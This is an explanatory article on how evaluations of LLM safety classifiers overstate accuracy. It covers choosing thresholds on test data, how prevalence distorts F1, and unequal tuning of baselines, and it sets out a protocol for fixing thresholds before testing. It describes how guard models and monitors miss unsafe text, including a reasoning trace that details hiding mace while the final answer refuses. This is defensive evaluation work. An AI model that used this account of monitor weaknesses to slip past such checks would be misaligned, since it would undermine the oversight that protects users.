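# How evaluations of LLM safety classifiers overstate results, and how to design ones that do not

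## What a safety classifier evaluation measures

A safety classifier is a model that labels text entering or leaving a large language model (LLM) as safe or unsafe, so that the system can block unsafe text. Developers also call it a guard model or guardrail model. Widely used examples are Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, from the research institute Ai2. To evaluate a classifier, researchers run it on texts whose correct labels they already know, count its errors, and often measure how long it takes to answer. The results depend on the evaluators' choices as well as on the classifier, and some of those choices make the classifier look more accurate or faster than it will be in use.

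### Where the classifier sits and what it returns

An input guard reads the user's prompt before the LLM does. An output guard reads the LLM's response before it reaches the user. According to *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, an undated comparison by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA, an input guard avoids running the main model on requests the system would refuse anyway, while an output guard catches harmful answers to innocent-looking requests. Some products use only one of them. A classifier can also work during generation. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents a streaming variant that judges each token (a small unit of text) as the LLM produces it, so the system can stop a response partway through.

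Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives the classifier one more text to check. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks how to hide mace from airport security. The model refuses in its final response, but its reasoning sets out ways to conceal the can. A classifier that reads only the response would correctly call it safe. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which text the classifier read.

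Classifiers also differ in what they return. Some return scores. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared 14 open-source guard models on 79,331 prompts. One of them, DuoGuard, gives a probability for each of 12 risk categories, and a prompt counts as unsafe if any of these probabilities exceeds 0.5. The score above which a classifier flags a prompt is called the threshold, and whoever runs the classifier can change it.

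Other classifiers generate their verdict as text. Artificial Analysis had to convert short JSON records, "harmful" or "unharmful" verdicts, and yes/no answers into a common safe-or-unsafe label. Written verdicts also depend on a threshold, which *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of guardrails for local linguistic contexts, describes as fixed. The study recovers a score from the probability that the model assigned to its first token, "safe" or "unsafe". *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, also takes its scores from the probabilities of those two words. Evaluators can use such a score to move the threshold of a text-generating classifier too.

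### Graders and data splits

A person or model, called the grader, supplies the reference label against which evaluators score the classifier. The grader and the classifier may both be language models that read the same text and answer "safe" or "unsafe", but evaluators treat only the grader's answer as the truth. For their benchmark, Wu and colleagues used three large models as graders and took the majority vote. Human experts relabelled the items for which no grader in the majority could quote supporting words from the text. The 18 guard models under test had no part in the labelling.

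A grader can also be a formula. For most of their data, Harsh and colleagues used toxicity scores from Perspective API, an automated scoring service, and labelled a text unsafe if its highest score exceeded 0.5. They call this cut-off a threshold too, but it sets the reference labels, so moving it changes which answers count as correct without changing the tested classifiers' verdicts.

Sound evaluations keep three sets of labelled data separate. Developers fit the model's parameters on the training set and make their remaining choices, including the threshold, on the validation set. They use the test set only to score the classifier after every choice is final. This separation matters because a setting that scores best on a particular set of items does so partly by fitting the quirks of those items, so its score on them is slightly too high. Qwen Team trained Qwen3Guard on more than 1.19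 million samples, used a validation set to tune the mix of safe and unsafe examples for some auxiliary models, and reported results on separate benchmarks.

### From counts to metrics

A constructed example, with numbers invented for illustration, will serve throughout. One classifier reads a mixed set of 1,000 prompts, of which 300 are unsafe and 700 safe. The share of unsafe items, here 30%, is the prevalence. With a strict threshold, meaning one that a score must be high to reach, the classifier produces these counts:

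| Reference label | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 240 (true positives, TP) | 60 (false negatives, FN) | 300 |
| Safe | 35 (false positives, FP) | 665 (true negatives, TN) | 700 |

This table is a confusion matrix, and the common metrics are ratios of its cells. Recall is the share of unsafe items that the classifier flags: 240/300, or 80%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe items that it flags: 35/700, or 5%. Some evaluators give specificity instead, which is 100% minus the FPR. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are unsafe: 240/275, or 87.3%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which simplifies to

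F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 480 / (480 + 35 + 60) = 83.5%.

True negatives do not appear in that formula. The 665 safe prompts that the classifier correctly let through earn it nothing directly.

None of these ratios is enough by itself. Recall is the easiest to satisfy, because a rule that flags everything has a recall of 100%. Harsh and colleagues nevertheless rank their 14 models by recall, on the ground that a missed harm costs more than a false alarm. Their winner, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, has a recall of 84.0%. Its published precision and accuracy imply that it also flagged about 46% of the safe prompts. (Those prompts all came from a collection of toxicity data, so they may be harder to clear than ordinary traffic.)

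Each threshold gives a classifier a recall and an FPR, and the pair is called an operating point. Suppose a loose threshold, which flags prompts with lower scores, gives the constructed classifier a recall of 90% and an FPR of 15%. The classifier then catches 30 more unsafe prompts in the mixed set and raises 70 more false alarms. The Qwen3Guard report uses "loose" in the opposite sense, so its "strict mode" flags more text and its "loose mode" flags less.

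Plotting recall against FPR for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly drawn unsafe item gets a higher score than a randomly drawn safe one, with ties counted as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For the constructed classifier, a curve drawn with straight lines through the two operating points has an area of 0.91 under it. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) notes that prevalence affects neither axis of the ROC curve, but that the curve reveals little about precision. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which introduces a classifier called LLaDA-Guard, reports AUPRC for the quality of the ranking and F1 at a threshold of 0.5 for performance at one setting. Both are useful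 because a deployed system runs at one threshold, and a good ranking does not ensure that the threshold is well chosen.

An AUROC means this only if the evaluators had scores to rank. Harsh and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.668 for ShieldGemma, which is exactly the average of its recall, 45.5%, and its specificity, which works out to 88.1%. That average is the area under a ROC curve with a single operating point, so the figure appears to come from yes-or-no verdicts and would not describe performance at other thresholds.

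### The always-unsafe rule

Recall looks only at unsafe items and FPR only at safe ones. Precision mixes the two groups, and F1 inherits the mixture. Siblini (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, illustrates this by deleting a random half of the positive items from a dataset: recall and FPR stay where they were, and precision falls. The formula for F1 in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) makes the dependence explicit. With recall r, false-positive rate f and prevalence p, it rearranges to

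F1 = 2pr / (p(1 + r) + f(1 − p)).

The second test set is attack-heavy, with 900 unsafe and 100 safe prompts. We assume the constructed classifier has the same recall and FPR on this set as on the first, though this may not hold for real attacks. The last row of the table below adds a rule that flags every prompt, regardless of its text.

| Constructed example | Recall | FPR | F1, mixed set (p = 0.3) | F1, attack-heavy set (p = 0.9) |
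|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | 80% | 5% | 83.5% | 88.6% |
| Loose threshold | 90% | 15% | 80.0% | 93.9% |
| Always unsafe | 100% | 100% | 46.2% | 94.7% |

On the attack-heavy set, a rule that flags every item without reading it has a higher F1 than the classifier at either threshold. Setting r = f = 1 in the formula gives the rule's F1 as 2p/(1 + p). *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that a classifier that cannot tell items apart has no better option. If it flags c of n items at random, its expected F1 is 2cp/(pn + c), which rises with c, so the best policy is to flag all n. *The Dutch Draw* (van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues, 2022) arrives at the same value and proposes it as the minimum that any new classifier should exceed. It argues that an F1 of 80% has hardly any meaning without such a baseline.

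Labeling every prompt unsafe gets an F1 of 70.7% on Harsh and colleagues' data, where 54.7% of the prompts are unsafe. Eight of the 14 guard models score lower. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them, because no operator would deploy a filter that blocks everything, and several of the eight are cautious models with high precision. But it shows that F1 on this dataset cannot separate a cautious classifier from a useless one.

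The same paper shows how prevalence can affect F1. When the researchers raised the cut-off for the reference labels from 0.3 to 0.7, the unsafe share of the dataset fell from 90.6% to 24.4%. Qwen3Guard's F1 fell from 81.9% to 49.4%, although its verdict on each prompt stayed the same. The always-unsafe rule would score 95.1% at the first cut-off and 39.2% at the second, so Qwen3Guard was 13.2 points below that baseline when its F1 was high and 10.2 points above it when its F1 was low. Prevalence does not explain all of the change in results, because the higher cut-off also leaves only the more blatant toxicity labelled "unsafe", and Qwen3Guard's recall rose from 71.2% to 92.3%.

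Prevalence can also distort comparisons between kinds of text. Wu and colleagues report that their 18 guard models average an F1 of 75.8% on prompts, 70.5% on final responses and 66.3% on reasoning traces, and they conclude that most models judge prompts better than responses. But 57% of their prompts are unsafe, compared with 45% of the responses and 46% of the traces. A classifier that always answered "unsafe" would score 72.6%, 62.1% and 63.0%, respectively. The average model beats that baseline by about 3 points on prompts and about 8 on responses, so the higher F1 on prompts may be largely due to prevalence. This assumes that the unsafe share of the scored prompts is about the same as in the full collection.

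Some datasets, such as the widely used collection of harmful prompts HarmBench, contain no safe items. *ExpGuard* (2026) marks the FPR on HarmBench as undefined because there are no safe items to divide by. Precision on such a dataset is 100% for any classifier that flags at least one item. The Qwen Team reports an F1 of 100.0% on HarmBench prompts for two of its models in strict mode, but a classifier that labels every item unsafe would get the same score. On other benchmarks, *ExpGuard* reports recall at a fixed FPR of 1% or 5%, so a classifier cannot score well by flagging everything.

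Ordinary traffic has a much lower share of unsafe prompts. In ToxicChat, a set of real prompts to a public chatbot, Artificial Analysis put the toxic share at roughly 7%. At that share, the always-unsafe rule would have an F1 of 13%. The constructed classifier, at its strict threshold, would have a precision of 55%, so nearly half of its alarms would be false. Its recall and FPR would be the same as on the attack-heavy set, where its precision was 99%.

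A reader who knows the prevalence can correct for all of this with simple arithmetic. Three other choices can inflate a result without showing in the headline figure: the threshold, the treatment of verdicts, and the latency measure. Evaluators who choose the threshold after seeing the test scores could report the constructed classifier at 83.5% on the mixed set and 93.9% on the attack-heavy one, although no single threshold achieves both. Evaluators must also decide how to count an answer that is neither "safe" nor "unsafe", whether it is an error message or a deliberate third label. Qwen3Guard has such a label, "controversial", and Harsh and colleagues, who disclose their choice, found that counting it as unsafe raised the model's recall from 46.8% to 84.0% and its rank from tenth to first. Finally, evaluators can report request latency, which is the time one request waits for its verdict,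 or amortised latency, which is the total processing time divided by the number of items and may be much shorter than any user's wait.

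## How choosing the threshold on test data inflates accuracy

Evaluators who try several thresholds on the test set and report the best result get an inflated score for two reasons. The first is sampling optimism. Every score on a finite test set contains some random error, and the highest of several scores tends to be one whose error was favourable. This effect shrinks as the test set grows. The second is per-dataset adaptation. Different datasets favour different thresholds, so a classifier that gets a new threshold for each dataset outscores the same classifier with one threshold for all of them, even with unlimited data.

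### Sampling optimism

Suppose evaluators measure a classifier's accuracy at k thresholds. Let X₁, …, Xₖ be the measured accuracies, and let μ₁, …, μₖ be the accuracies that the same thresholds would have on an endless supply of similar prompts. Each measured accuracy is right on average, so the expected value of Xᵢ is μᵢ. On any particular test set, the largest of the X values is at least as large as each of the others. That remains true after averaging over all the test sets the evaluators might have drawn:

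E[max(X₁, …, Xₖ)] ≥ max(μ₁, …, μₖ).

The two sides are equal only if one threshold comes out on top every time. Otherwise the winning score overstates even the best threshold's true accuracy. The winner may also not be the best threshold, which widens the gap between the reported score and later performance. (The argument is exact for accuracy, recall and FPR. F1 is a ratio of counts and has a small bias of its own, but behaves in much the same way.)

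If five candidates are independent and all have true accuracy a, the expected excess on n test items is about 1.16 × √(a(1 − a)/n), where 1.16 is the expected maximum of five draws from a standard normal distribution. At a true accuracy of 80%, this is 6.6 percentage points with 50 items and 0.7 points with 5,000. For any k candidates, the expected excess is at most √(ln k / (2n)), whatever their true accuracies and however closely they are related. This cruder limit is 12.7 points for five candidates with 50 items and 1.3 points with 5,000.

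A classifier's accuracies at different thresholds are far from independent, because two thresholds give different verdicts only on items whose scores lie between them. Moving the constructed classifier from its strict to its loose threshold changes only 100 of the 1,000 verdicts on the mixed set. The two accuracies therefore share most of their sampling error, and choosing the higher one inflates accuracy by less than the formula for independent candidates gives. For the same reason, choosing the best of a thousand closely spaced thresholds inflates accuracy much less than choosing the best of a thousand unrelated classifiers.

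Medical researchers have measured the effect for a single cut-off. When a blood test or questionnaire returns a number, doctors need a cut-off above which they treat the result as positive, and studies often pick the one that works best on their own patients. *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection of optimal cutoff* (Leeflang, Moons and colleagues, 2008) simulated such studies at different sample sizes. Each simulated study used the cut-off that maximised the Youden index, which is sensitivity (the medical name for recall) plus specificity minus 1. When true sensitivity and specificity were both 84%, studies of 40 patients estimated them at about 90%, and studies of 200 patients at about 86%. Moving a cut-off can raise one only by lowering the other, so no cut-off could have achieved the small studies' estimates for both.

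The chosen cut-off also varies from sample to sample. *Data driven methods distort optimal cutoffs and accuracy estimate* (2021) used 13,255 records of a screening questionnaire for postnatal depression and drew 1,000 random samples at each of several sizes. The cut-off that appeared optimal ranged from 5 to 17 in samples of 100 records and from 6 to 16 in samples of 200.

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, studied the same problem for settings that affect training. They used cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on most of the data and scores it on the rest. Some researchers choose the settings once, using all the data, before running cross-validation, so every item they score has already influenced the settings. Cawley and Talbot compared this shortcut with choosing the settings again in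 every round, using a classifier with two settings on 13 datasets. The shortcut gave a lower error rate on all 13, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points, and the difference exceeded twice its standard error on 11.

Those biases can exceed the differences between classifiers that researchers publish. The largest, 1.19 points, occurred on a breast cancer dataset where three classifiers had error rates within 0.23 points of one another in a separate experiment with proper selection. A threshold gives evaluators less freedom than two training settings do, so these figures do not estimate the bias from a threshold sweep. They do show that tuning very few settings can reverse a close comparison.

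### Per-dataset adaptation

The constructed classifier shows the other effect with no random error at all, because a different threshold wins on each set.

| Constructed example | F1, mixed set | F1, attack-heavy set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold on both | 83.5% | 88.6% | 86.0% |
| Loose threshold on both | 80.0% | 93.9% | 87.0% |
| Better threshold for each set | 83.5% | 93.9% | 88.7% |

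Choosing a separate threshold for each test set raises the average F1 by 1.7 points over the best that a single threshold can reach. The gain would be the same if each set held a million prompts, as long as recall and FPR did not change. The classifier does reach each F1 in the last row at some threshold, but an operator could not deploy a filter that switches between those thresholds, because incoming prompts are not labeled with the dataset they resemble.

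In this example only prevalence differs between the sets. The attack-heavy set has few safe prompts to flag by mistake, so a looser threshold gives a higher F1. The best threshold can also move because a classifier gives systematically higher or lower scores to one kind of text. *FREA* (2026), a chemistry benchmark on whether proposed reactions are feasible, measured this effect. It fixed each model's threshold on 10,000 held-out pairs and compared it with a threshold tuned on each of the benchmark's four sources. Keeping the fixed threshold lowered one model's balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity, which does not depend on prevalence) by 1.8, 1.9, 7.3 and 15.0 points on the four sources. Some of that loss may be due to the tuned thresholds fitting chance patterns in the data they were scored on. But the fixed threshold came from a large sample, and collecting more of the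 same data would not have moved it towards the best value for the source where it did worst.

The inflation can also be close to zero. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which introduces a detector of AI-generated text, made the same comparison on four benchmarks. For the released version of the detector, tuning the threshold to the benchmark would have gained only 0.01, 0.10 and 0.25 points of balanced accuracy on three of them. The detector's scores separate the two classes well on these three, and on two of them accuracy hardly changes over a wide range of thresholds. Nearly all the gain would have come on the fourth benchmark, where rewriting had moved the scores closer together and accuracy falls quickly on either side of the best threshold. Tuning the threshold on test data therefore inflates accuracy most on the benchmarks that are hard for the classifier.

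Proper data splits do not remove this effect. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) presents guard models for images and text that score each item from 0 to 100. For each benchmark, it uses the threshold with the highest F1, chosen only on the official validation split if there is one. Using a validation split prevents sampling optimism on those benchmarks, but the average still describes a classifier retuned for every dataset. *Gate AI* (2026) instead uses one threshold for all sources, and reports how much the thresholds would vary if each source had its own.

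Tuning the threshold for each dataset is legitimate when it matches the intended use. A company that will label a sample of its own traffic and set the threshold on it before launch needs to know how well the classifier performs after such tuning. If the company will keep the default threshold instead, it needs to know how well the classifier performs at that threshold.

### How much a threshold sweep gained in practice

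*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector of jailbreaks and prompt injections (text meant to override an LLM's safeguards or instructions) that averages the scores of three small neural networks. On the team's own benchmark of 50 LLM-generated prompts, the detector's F1 was 77% at a threshold of 0.5 and 92% at 0.65. The abstract reports the 92%, with a note that the threshold was calibrated and that some information may have leaked between training and test data.

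The paper gives conflicting accounts of where the 0.65 threshold came from. According to the methods section, it came from a validation set, and according to a table note, it came from a separate hold-out set. But a figure caption describes the F1 scores as maxima from a threshold sweep on the 50-prompt benchmark, and the text calls the 92% a result on the validation set. The simplest reading is that Neves and colleagues used the same 50 prompts for both tuning and testing. They themselves warn against tuning on the final test set, because it leaks data and makes the estimate too optimistic. They also describe the 50-prompt evaluation as a feasibility probe that cannot support claims of statistical significance.

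If about half of the 50 prompts are attacks, about ten fewer mistakes would account for the whole rise from 77% to 92%. Much of the rise is probably a real improvement on such prompts, since the scores ran high and a threshold of 0.5 produced many false alarms. But the team also used these prompts to compare at least eight versions of the system, each at its own best threshold, so the 92% is the best result across both versions and thresholds.

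The second test used 200 prompts from JBB-Behaviors, a public jailbreak benchmark that the researchers call blind. F1 there was 71.4%, and they report the drop from 92% as a generalisation gap of about 21 points. The 71.4% is again the best result of a threshold sweep, this time at 0.80. F1 at the frozen threshold of 0.65 can be no higher, so the true gap is at least as large. The recall and FPR in the paper's table imply that half of these prompts are unsafe, so labelling every prompt unsafe would give an F1 of 66.7%. GuardNet's best F1 is less than 5 points above that, and at that threshold it flags 53% of the safe prompts.

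GuardNet's results don't show how much of the 15-point gain came from luck and how much from a better-placed threshold. Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Just Ask Jev*. They tested Jev, a commercial model that answers questions about a text with probabilities, as a detector of deception, jailbreaks and other failures across 44 benchmarks. At a threshold of 0.5, the median F1 was 70.6%. When they chose the threshold on one half of each benchmark and scored the other half, the median rose to 82.2%. When they chose the threshold on the same items they scored, the median rose to 84.9%.

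Roughly 12 points of the improvement therefore remain on fresh items from the same benchmark, and nearly 3 points disappear. The remaining 12 points still depend on choosing a threshold for each benchmark, so an operator could not expect them without labelled data from the same source. Part of the 3-point loss may come from a slightly worse choice of threshold, since half a benchmark leaves fewer items to choose it on. These benchmarks average only about 160 items each, and the share of the improvement due to luck should be lower on larger ones.

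### Less visible forms of the same choice

Reporting recall at a fixed FPR involves choosing a threshold, though the choice is easy to miss. To calculate "recall at 1% FPR", evaluators usually draw the ROC curve on the test data and read off the recall where the FPR is 1%. The threshold at that point gives exactly 1% only on those particular safe prompts. With 100 safe prompts, a 1% FPR is one false alarm, so a single prompt's score sets the threshold. Even if future traffic comes from the same source, the true FPR at that threshold will exceed 3% about one time in 20. With 1,000 safe prompts, the tenth-highest score sets the threshold, and the true FPR will usually lie between 0.4% and 1.7%.

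A change of dataset can cause a much larger error. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) set thresholds on training data to keep the FPR within 5%, then applied them to a separate benchmark, HoliSafe-Bench. When each model's score was averaged over 15 wordings of the safety question, the FPR on the new data ranged from 2.6% to 27.0% across models. With one selected wording, it ranged from 0.4% to 52.1%. Reading recall off the test curve at 5% FPR would have hidden these errors, because every model would have appeared to have an FPR of exactly 5%.

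Choosing the question's wording based on test scores also inflates results, even for AUROC, which needs no threshold. Guo and colleagues had between 15 and 40 methods of questioning Jev about each benchmark and combining its answers. To avoid this inflation, they selected the best method on half the items and scored it on the other half. Questions written for the specific failure then improved AUROC over a generic question by only 0.006, with a confidence interval that included zero.

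Developers can make the same mistake when choosing among versions of a model saved at different points in training. For one model, *FREA* reports an average AUROC of 74.6% for the version it uses and 77.0% for the version that scores best on the benchmark's own labels. *FREA* calls the higher figure an optimistic upper bound.

Choosing between category mappings is like choosing between two thresholds. Qwen3Guard's strict mode counts "controversial" as unsafe, and its loose mode does not. *SafeAtlas-VL* lists the two modes separately, so each average reflects a single rule. An evaluator who reported whichever mode did better on each benchmark would be adapting to the dataset, even without mentioning a threshold. Harsh and colleagues' results for the two mappings suggest that the effect could be large.

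### Tuned classifiers and untuned baselines

A comparison can mislead even when the new classifier's own score is sound. If its developers tune its threshold but leave its competitors at the default of 0.5, part of the reported lead comes from the tuning. *SEA-SafeguardBench* varied the threshold for three models and found that the F1 of two of them, ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, peaked near 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose. It argues that the usual fixed threshold of 0.5 is often a poor choice and may significantly understate what these models can do.

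Lipton and colleagues also proved that if a classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the best F1 the classifier can reach. F1 cannot exceed 100%, so that threshold is never above 0.5, and a peak below 0.5 is to be expected. But a peak at 0.1 would imply a best F1 of only 20%, and flagging everything already gives about 67% on the class-balanced subsets that supply most of the benchmark's prompts. The two models must therefore be assigning probabilities that are much too low for unsafe text. At a threshold of 0.5, a competitor with better-calibrated scores would beat them even if it ranked the prompts no better.

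The GuardNet paper's results on JBB-Behaviors appear to be such a case. The table lists each model's maximum F1 from a threshold sweep, and gives 13.7% and 0% for two outside classifiers. A complete sweep would give every model at least 66.7%, because a threshold of zero flags every prompt and has that F1 on this set. The sweep must have missed the best thresholds for both classifiers, while GuardNet's 71.4% is its actual maximum. On AUROC, which is a fairer comparison here, GuardNet still leads with 74.7% against 57.4% and 60.0%, but by far less than the F1 scores suggest.

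Cawley and Talbot show that unequal tuning can make one classifier look better than others when it is not. When they selected settings properly for three classifiers, the average ranks over the 13 datasets were 1.92, 2.00 and 2.08, which gives no evidence that any of them is better. They then let one classifier use a common shortcut, tuning on the first five splits of the data and reusing the median settings on every split. Its average rank improved to 1.23, and it was significantly better than both others on a standard statistical test. Cawley and Talbot call the difference "entirely spurious". When all three used the shortcut, the same classifier still ranked first on average, because its method of choosing settings was more prone to overfitting and so benefited more from it.

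Some evaluators respond by fixing the threshold at 0.5 for every model. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) does this and rejects what it calls the common practice of tuning each model before comparing them. This was reasonable in its case because its development data contained no harmless prompts, so tuning would have lowered the thresholds with no penalty for false alarms. A shared default prevents selection on the test set, but it does not make the comparison fair, because a score of 0.5 from ShieldGemma can mean something quite different from the same score from another model.

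Threshold sweeps on test data are still worth publishing. *SEA-SafeguardBench* uses its sweep to show how precision and recall trade off, and takes its main results from AUPRC, which covers all thresholds. The sweep also shows that Gemma-3 27B, a general-purpose model used as a classifier, tends to flag too much, and that changing the threshold barely changes its results. An operator could not reduce its false alarms much by adjusting the threshold, and neither AUPRC nor F1 at 0.5 would show that.

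A threshold sweep is informative in this way when evaluators show the whole curve for every model on the same items, and use it to learn whether a default threshold is badly placed or whether the model can be tuned at all. With thousands of prompts, as here, chance inflates the peak accuracy only slightly. But a sweep on one benchmark cannot show whether the peak will be at the same threshold on other data. The best threshold was near 0.1 for ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3, but for GuardNet it was 0.65 on one set of prompts and 0.80 on another.

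## How to choose and report a threshold

Evaluators can avoid both kinds of inflation by fixing the threshold before they see any test scores, and by using one threshold wherever the deployed system would use one. The steps, in order, are:

1. State the objective in a form that picks out one threshold, such as "the highest recall with an FPR of at most 1% on ordinary customer prompts".
2. Split the labelled data into a validation set and a test set, keeping near-duplicates on the same side.
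3. Find the threshold that meets the objective on the validation set.
4. Freeze it, along with the model version, the wording of the safety question, the mapping of labels such as "controversial", and the treatment of failed verdicts.
5. Score the test set once and report the result, including the FPR.

Near-duplicates matter because attack datasets often contain many rewordings of one prompt. If one wording is in the validation set and another is in the test set, the test partly repeats the data used to set the threshold. *Gate AI*, in which Ryle Goehausen and Marcus Sousa evaluate their company's detector of prompt injections and jailbreaks, describes a way to find such pairs that takes little compute. The method cuts each prompt into overlapping sequences of five characters and groups two prompts if about 80% of the distinct sequences found in either prompt occur in both. It misses heavy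 paraphrases and translations, so evaluators who know that several prompts came from one template should group them directly.

Scoring the test set only once is the hardest rule to follow. If evaluators adjust the threshold after seeing a disappointing result, the test set becomes a second validation set, and they need new data for the final score.

Even a sound procedure will miss its target by some margin. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, placed Jev in front of a small LLM and measured how often the whole system failed to answer a safe prompt. They used 60% of their data to choose a threshold that kept this refusal rate at or below 10%. On the other 40%, the rate was 14.0%. That part held only about 100 safe prompts, so the excess was four prompts. The gap between the two rates is about one standard error, which chance could easily explain.

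An operator who must keep the false-alarm rate within a cap therefore needs a safety margin. Suppose the cap is 10% and the validation set has 150 safe prompts. A threshold that produces 15 false alarms on that set has slightly more than an even chance of exceeding the cap on new prompts from the same source. A threshold that produces only 8 has about a 3% chance.

### Which objective to use

On benchmarks, the threshold is usually chosen to maximize F1. This threshold depends on the share of unsafe items in the validation set, so it suits a classifier that will be used on data with a similar share, such as one that sorts messages users have already reported. It is a poor choice for live traffic if the validation set is mostly attacks.

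A cap on the FPR suits an operator who knows how many false alarms users or reviewers will tolerate. At an FPR of 1%, a service that receives a million safe prompts a day blocks 10,000 of them. Goehausen and Sousa say they chose 1% because operators report that users start to ignore or bypass a detector above roughly that rate. The FPR does not depend on the prevalence of attacks, so the threshold still meets the cap if attacks become more common, as long as the safe prompts remain similar.

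Some developers fix recall instead. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), which seeks formal guarantees for guard models, sets a "pessimistic threshold" at the lowest score of any known harmful item, so that the classifier misses none of them. The guarantee covers only those items. If there are 100 of them, the classifier will miss about 1% of new harmful items from the same source on average.

Expected cost is the most complete objective, but it needs the most information. If C_miss is the cost of letting an unsafe prompt through, C_alarm the cost of blocking a safe one, and p the prevalence in deployment, the expected cost per prompt is

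C_miss × p × (1 − recall) + C_alarm × (1 − p) × FPR.

In the constructed example, moving from the strict to the loose threshold raises recall and FPR by 10 points each. The loose threshold is better if C_miss × p exceeds C_alarm × (1 − p), where p is the share of prompts that are unsafe and C_miss and C_alarm are the harms from a miss and a false alarm. A miss therefore has to be more than 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm if 30% of prompts are unsafe, and more than 99 times as bad if 1% are. The Youden index, which *Beyond Red-Teaming* uses for its other threshold, gives recall and FPR equal weight whatever the prevalence. On traffic with 1% unsafe prompts, this is equivalent to treating one miss as being as bad as 99 false alarms, and few developers who use the index state such a preference.

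If a classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, developers can calculate the lowest-cost threshold directly. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026), a study of filters that keep planted documents out of the material an LLM consults, restates the standard result that an item should be blocked if its probability of being unsafe is at least 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is C_miss divided by C_alarm. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.09. This assumes that the probabilities are accurate at the prevalence where the classifier runs. Kumar and Sahaym report that this assumption failed for their own filter, which they calibrated on data in which 34% of the documents were planted and ran where the share ranged from 9% to 75%. Without accurate probabilities, developers can calculate the cost at each candidate threshold on validation data, using the deployment prevalence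 in the formula instead of the validation set's.

*Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) argues that the reported metric must match how developers choose the threshold, whatever the objective. A developer who tunes for F1 and then reports recall at a 1% FPR is reporting performance at a threshold that nobody will use.

### Nested cross-validation for small datasets

A single split is wasteful when labels are scarce, because every prompt in the test set is one fewer for choosing the threshold. Nested cross-validation lets each prompt serve as test data once without influencing the threshold that judges it. Goehausen and Sousa applied it to 12,111 prompts from 16 public datasets:

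1. They divided the prompts into five outer folds of about 2,400, with the same share of attacks in each.
2. They set one fold aside and split the remaining 9,700 or so prompts into 85% for training and 15% for validation.
3. They trained the detector on the 85%. They used the 15% to decide when to stop training and to find the threshold with the highest F1.
4. They applied that model and threshold to the fold they had set aside.
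5. They repeated steps 2 to 4 for the other four folds, so that every prompt received a score from a model that had not trained on it.

A ready-made guard model needs no training, so evaluators only have to choose a threshold on four folds of the data, apply it to the fifth, and repeat until each fold has been held out once.

The five thresholds in *Gate AI* were 0.65, 0.20, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.55. Goehausen and Sousa describe them as tightly clustered, but they span almost half the scale. F1 hardly varied, staying between 98.48% and 98.68%. When a classifier separates most prompts well, F1 is nearly flat around its peak, so small accidents in the validation data determine which threshold maximizes it. (Each fold also has its own trained model, so a score of 0.5 need not mean quite the same thing in all five.) The stable F1 should not reassure an operator who cares about false alarms, because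 the FPR can change several-fold while F1 barely changes.

Nested cross-validation estimates how well the whole selection procedure works, but it does not by itself supply a threshold to deploy. To get one, developers can rerun the selection on all the data or combine the thresholds from the folds. Goehausen and Sousa combine them by taking the median, 0.50. They report results for that threshold, which also maximises F1, and for a stricter one that keeps the pooled FPR at or below 1%. The last column of the table shows F1 calculated for traffic in which 1% of prompts are unsafe, assuming the same recall and FPR.

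| Objective | Recall | FPR | F1 on the benchmark data | F1 at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest F1 with FPR ≤ 1% | 95.4% | 1.0% | 97.4% | about 65% |
| Highest F1 | 98.9% | 4.2% | 98.7% | about 32% |

Labeling every prompt unsafe gives an F1 of 84.4% on this data, according to the paper. This implies that about 73% of the prompts are attacks and roughly 3,300 are safe. Compared with the looser threshold, the stricter one avoids about 100 false alarms and misses about 300 more attacks. The looser threshold has the higher F1 because attacks are common in the benchmark. If only 1% of prompts were attacks, it would have half the F1 of the stricter one, so the FPR cap was the better objective for a detector that will screen ordinary traffic.

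### Where that protocol still leaks

Goehausen and Sousa chose the stricter threshold outside the nested procedure. In Section 2.6 of their paper, they say they searched for it on the pooled out-of-fold predictions, which are the scores each prompt received from the model that had not trained on it. They then evaluated the threshold on those same predictions. In Section 2.7, they say instead that the threshold came from the inner validation data, but the abstract and results section support the first account.

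A practical reason to search the pooled predictions is that they include more safe prompts. Each inner validation set holds about 1,450 prompts, about 390 of them safe, so a 1% cap on the false-alarm rate allows three false alarms, compared with about 33 in the pooled data. A second round of cross-validation within each set of four folds would have provided about 2,600 safe prompts for choosing the threshold, without using the fold under test.

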